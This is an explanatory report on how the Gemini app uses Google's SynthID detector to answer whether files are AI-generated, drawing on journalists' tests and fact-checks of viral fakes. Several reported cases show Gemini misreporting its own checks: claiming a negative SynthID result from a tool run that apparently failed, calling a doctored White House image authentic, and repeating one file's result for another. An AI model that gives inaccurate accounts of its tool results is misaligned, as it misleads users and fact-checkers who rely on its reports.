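The article does not prescribe a particular technology, but a Code of Practice that the European Commission finalised on 20 July 2026 calls for at least two layers of marking on images, audio and video. Google signed the code four days later. Nano Banana Pro images from the Gemini app had carried both a watermark and a credential since November 2025, so the two-layer rule required little change for those images.

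Article 50(2) applies to the companies that make AI content, so it does not by itself stop a social platform from removing a credential on upload. A California law signed in October 2025 addresses that part of the problem by requiring large platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available" to users.

Companies that signed the EU Code also have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems interoperable, so that users don't need a separate tool for each company's watermark. Google has pointed to its SynthID partnerships as its way of meeting that requirement. This works for companies that adopt SynthID, but not all have, including Anthropic, which in August 2026 chose its own watermark for text, together with C2PA records for files.

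## How the Gemini app turns a detection into an answer

In the Gemini app, a language model writes the reply, and the user never sees the detector's score. For the reply to be correct, the app has to call the detector, match the result to the right file and describe that result accurately. Journalists have documented apparent mistakes at each step.

### From upload to reply

A check starts when a signed-in user uploads a file and types a question. Google's help page suggests asking whether Google AI created or edited the file, "Is this AI-generated?" or "Is this a real video?" The watermark detector can address only the first question. The other two may lead the language model to go beyond what the detector found.

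Gemini then calls the detector as a separate tool. At launch, Android Authority noticed a new SynthID entry among Gemini's connected apps, the services the chatbot can use. The detector returns its result to the language model, which writes the reply and may add its own comments on the picture, such as pointing out garbled text or a strange hand.

The app accepts one file at a time, up to 100 megabytes, and Google limits how many checks a person can make in a 24-hour period.

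| Type of file | Maximum length | Approximate limit in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Image | – | 10 checks |
| Video | 90 seconds | 10 checks, up to 5 minutes in total |
| Audio | 1 hour | 10 checks, up to 3 hours in total |

Ten images a day is enough for someone checking a few pictures, but not for a newsroom covering a major event. The five-minute video limit is also restrictive, because three 90-second clips use up most of it.

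Google also advises users to crop screenshots tightly around the image and not to upload collages. The cropping advice matters because many people will find a suspicious picture in a social media post and screenshot the whole post.

As of August 2026, Gemini could read Content Credentials on its website and in its Android app but not yet on iPhones, so two people could upload the same file on different devices and get different amounts of information.

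### What Google says a negative result means

The help page lists three possible results of a search for the watermark:

- The detector finds a watermark, which means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file.
- The detector finds no watermark, which, according to Google, means that its AI did not create or edit the file, though another company's AI may have.
- The result is unclear, for example because the picture is too simple to hold a watermark or the AI edit was too small to leave a detectable one.

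Google's explanation of a negative result is too strong. Further down the same page, Google contradicts it by warning that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. A negative result shows only that the detector did not find Google's watermark.

Gemini has made the same mistake in its replies. TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made* tested the app in November 2025 with a random picture from the internet. Gemini replied that the picture was "not made with Google AI" and that it could not tell whether other AI tools were involved. That caveat allows for other companies' generators, but not for a Google image with a damaged watermark.

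The unclear result resembles the option to abstain in Google DeepMind's paper on SynthID. But the help page's examples are images that never had a strong watermark, not images damaged later. If an image has been badly compressed, Gemini may therefore report that Google's AI did not make it, rather than give an unclear result.

### Judging images by eye

When the detector finds no SynthID watermark, Gemini can still give an opinion based on how the picture looks. Reporters tested this in the first days after launch, when ChatGPT images did not yet carry SynthID.

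PetaPixel's *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* describes a test with three images. Gemini correctly reported that a real photograph was not from Google AI. It found no watermark in a ChatGPT image but listed "several tell-tale signs" of AI, including distorted Starbucks logos, and named ChatGPT as a possible source. It found SynthID in a photograph of a man among meerkats that the tester had edited with Google's AI, and described the animals' behaviour as unrealistic.

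All three answers were right, but the evidence for them varied greatly in strength. The watermark in the meerkat picture was strong evidence, and the comment about animal behaviour added almost nothing. For the ChatGPT image, Gemini had only visual signs as evidence. TechRadar's tester also uploaded a ChatGPT image, and Gemini correctly judged it to be AI-generated, but with little apparent confidence.

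*Gemini's AI Image Detector Only Scratches the Surface. That's Not Good Enough*, Reed's commentary for the technology site CNET, was more critical. Reed found that the watermark check worked well, even on a screenshot, but called asking a chatbot about an image without a watermark "almost worthless".

One of Reed's tests shows why. Reed used Nano Banana Pro to make a picture of a cat lying on a Monopoly board, then asked several chatbots whether it was AI-generated. The Gemini app on a phone found the watermark immediately. Without it, the answers depended on the model and the day:

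- Gemini 3, Google's newest model at the time, gave a detailed explanation of why the picture was AI-generated.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, the default model, judged it to be a real photograph.
- ChatGPT gave opposite answers on two different days, each with a long explanation.
- Two versions of Anthropic's Claude judged it to be real.

"Almost worthless" may be a little harsh, since Gemini judged both PetaPixel's and TechRadar's ChatGPT images correctly. But Reed found that chatbots did best on images with obvious flaws, such as badly drawn text, which a careful person could also spot. They are least useful on convincing fakes, where people most need help. These tests are a year old, and both the chatbots and the image generators have changed since.

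Reed also tested Gemini's browser version, which did not yet have the check that had reached the mobile app. Reed gave it an infographic that Google had sent reporters as a sample of Nano Banana Pro's work, and Gemini replied that its SynthID tool had found no sign of AI. When Reed asked it to try again, it reported an error with the tool. The mobile app found the watermark in the same infographic. The browser version had therefore reported a negative result from a check that probably never ran, and a user who did not ask twice would have had no reason to doubt it.

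### Three answers about a White House image

On 22 January 2026, the White House posted an image of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide*, published by The Intercept, describes what happened when the outlet's reporters asked Gemini about the White House image.

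The Intercept uploaded the White House file, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version to Gemini. Gemini linked the first two to Google AI, citing SynthID, but did not link Noem's. The Intercept treated this reply as confirmation from Google and published a story.

A few hours later, a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company could not reproduce the result, asked for the files, and then asked whether The Intercept could get the same result again. The Intercept could not. Gemini now called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It also described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which fits Noem's photograph but not the White House image.

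The reporters tried again within the hour. This time Gemini referred to SynthID and replied that the image was not made with Google AI.

The claim that the image was authentic was wrong. Even the White House did not dispute that it was doctored, and its spokesperson responded, "The memes will continue."

It is much harder to tell whether Google's AI made the change. The detector may have wrongly found a watermark at first or missed a real one later. The language model may also have misreported a result. Google's detector was the only easy way to look for the watermark, so nobody outside the company could repeat the check independently.

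The Intercept had kept screenshots of the replies but not the exact wording of its first question. It gave Google the files and a description of the question so the company could search its records. Google's Katelin Jabbari said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy and nobody there had been able to reproduce the first result. After further questions, Jabbari wrote, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

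A newsroom in this position today could upload the file to Google's SynthID Detector portal, which would at least remove the chatbot as a possible source of the error.

### Repeating the result for another file

In July 2026, Lead Stories found a fault that, unlike The Intercept's first result, was easy to reproduce. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, by Schenk, one of the site's founders, describes the tests. Lead Stories had received contradictory answers while checking whether a video contained a watermark, so Schenk set up a controlled test.

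Schenk used Gemini to make a picture of a robot and animate it into a short video, then took a real photograph and recorded a real clip with a phone. Schenk opened four chats, uploaded two files to each, one after the other, and asked about SynthID each time.

| First file | Second file | Gemini's result for the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI image | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI image | Real photograph | Watermark (wrong) |
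| AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

In every chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second. This also happened when the files were of different types. After checking an image without a watermark, Gemini reported no watermark in a video that had one. Several colleagues reproduced the fault with their own files.

Gemini displayed a graphic after every question to show that it was contacting a detection tool, so users had good reason to think the app had checked the new file. Schenk suspected the mix-up happened between the call to the detector and the reply, and advised people to start a new chat for each file.

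Lead Stories' retest appeared to confirm the fix that Google reported on 16 July. Schenk's test does not show when the fault began, so anyone who relied on an earlier conversation that included several files should check those files again.

Nobody has shown that this fault caused the contradictory answers The Intercept received, and the two cases look different. Gemini gave The Intercept different verdicts on different files in a single reply, then changed its verdict on the same image in later tests.

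### Viral fakes that SynthID exposed

The check has also worked on viral images. A few days after the launch, people shared pictures of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives together in a small apartment and a car park, and one picture got nearly 9 million views on X. According to Gizmodo's *Those Viral Photos of Elon and Zuck Are AI*, Gemini found the SynthID watermark in all of them.

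The SynthID watermark does not show how much of a picture Google's AI changed, so Gizmodo's statement that if Gemini finds SynthID in a photo, "you know it's not real" is not a safe rule. It was true of these pictures, but PetaPixel's meerkat picture was a photograph edited with Google's AI.

The best-documented success came on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A fake photograph of agents leading Maduro from an aircraft spread before any real one was available. PolitiFact gave Gemini uncropped versions of the image, and Gemini found the watermark. Ian Weber, who had apparently created the image, later wrote on X that it was made with AI. Particle.news' *Fact-Checkers Expose AI Fakes of Maduro Capture*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, adds that the creator told the news agency AFP he had used Nano Banana Pro and cropped out a watermark.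 The watermark he cropped out must have been the visible sparkle, since the invisible one was still there.

This case is stronger evidence than most because the creator's account independently supports Gemini's answer. It also shows that the result can depend on which copy is checked. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that one widely shared version was harder to check because it looked like a photograph of a television screen. A clearer version of the same image revealed the watermark. Full Fact likewise found that Google's reverse image search flagged only certain versions as "made with Google AI".

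Speed also mattered. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* reports that members of its network used SynthID to debunk the image hours before the White House released a real photograph. The positive result gave fact-checkers firm evidence to publish during those hours, when a negative one would have been of little use.

In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) ran a fake hospital photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell through OpenAI's checker, which found a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools. The Gemini app could not recognise OpenAI's watermarks, so someone who asked it about the image would probably have received a negative result.

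On 12 July 2026, Senator McConnell's office released a photograph of him in recovery. PolitiFact reports that social media users, including the activist Laura Loomer, quickly claimed that parts of it looked AI-generated. A watermark check is poorly suited to settling such disputes.

### Checking without a chatbot

OpenAI's checker is a web page rather than a chat. It looks for an OpenAI watermark and an OpenAI Content Credential and reports what it finds. iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI's image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images* describes one test in which the checker found the watermark in a ChatGPT image but reported that the Content Credentials were missing, so a user could see which evidence supported the result.

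OpenAI also explains a negative result more accurately than Google's help page for Gemini does. OpenAI says its tools may still have processed the file, for instance before it began marking its output. Google's SynthID Detector portal is more careful than the help page. According to Rijo, the portal gives one of two fixed results, "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected", and explains that the second does not entirely rule out AI.

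| | Gemini app | SynthID Detector portal | OpenAI's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID watermarks it recognises | Google's | Google's, OpenAI's, Nvidia's and Kakao's | OpenAI's |
| Content Credentials | From any company with a compatible product | Not checked | OpenAI's |
| Form of the answer | A reply from a language model | One of two fixed results | A report on the signals found |
| Company's explanation of a negative | Google AI did not make or edit the file | AI remains possible | OpenAI's tools remain possible |

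A separate checker avoids the chatbot's mistakes, but it doesn't make the watermark easier to detect. In a small test in July 2026, eWeek found that OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it, while Gemini recognised a cropped image from Google's AI. People also have to know that a separate checker exists, and Google's portal requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

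Many people already have the Gemini app, and it can answer follow-up questions. Google could keep these advantages and avoid much of the confusion by always showing the detector's result in fixed wording, separate from the language model's comments.

Google's and OpenAI's checkers miss each other's images even though both companies use SynthID. SynthID is a family of watermarking systems, as Rijo explains, and software needs the matching detector to find a particular watermark. OpenAI says its tool finds SynthID watermarks "originating from OpenAI". Google's portal can recognise both companies' watermarks, so one service can technically detect both. The likeliest explanation is that Google has not connected the Gemini app to the detectors for its partners' watermarks. Simons reported that this limit still applied on 7 October 2026.

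Content Credentials partly fill the gap, because Gemini may be able to identify an original ChatGPT file from its signed record, though not a screenshot of it.

### How to read a reply

If Gemini reports that SynthID found a watermark, that is strong evidence that Google's AI made or edited at least part of the file. False alarms are rare but do happen, so anyone about to publish an accusation should repeat the check in a new chat or on the portal, and save the file, the question and the answer. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images but does not recommend it as the only source.

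If Gemini replies that an image was "not made with Google AI", it is safer to take this to mean that it found no Google watermark. A clearer or less heavily cropped copy may give a different result. The portal can also check for watermarks from Google's partners.

Very simple pictures, one of Google's examples, may produce an unclear result whether or not AI made them, so an unclear result is not even weak evidence of AI.

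A summary of Content Credentials is only as reliable as the company that signed the record.

If Gemini calls an image real or fake without mentioning SynthID or Content Credentials, even if it cites details like lighting and hands, the answer is based only on the language model's reading of the image. The user can start a new chat and ask specifically for a SynthID check. If the reply still doesn't mention a result from the detector, the portal is a better place to check.
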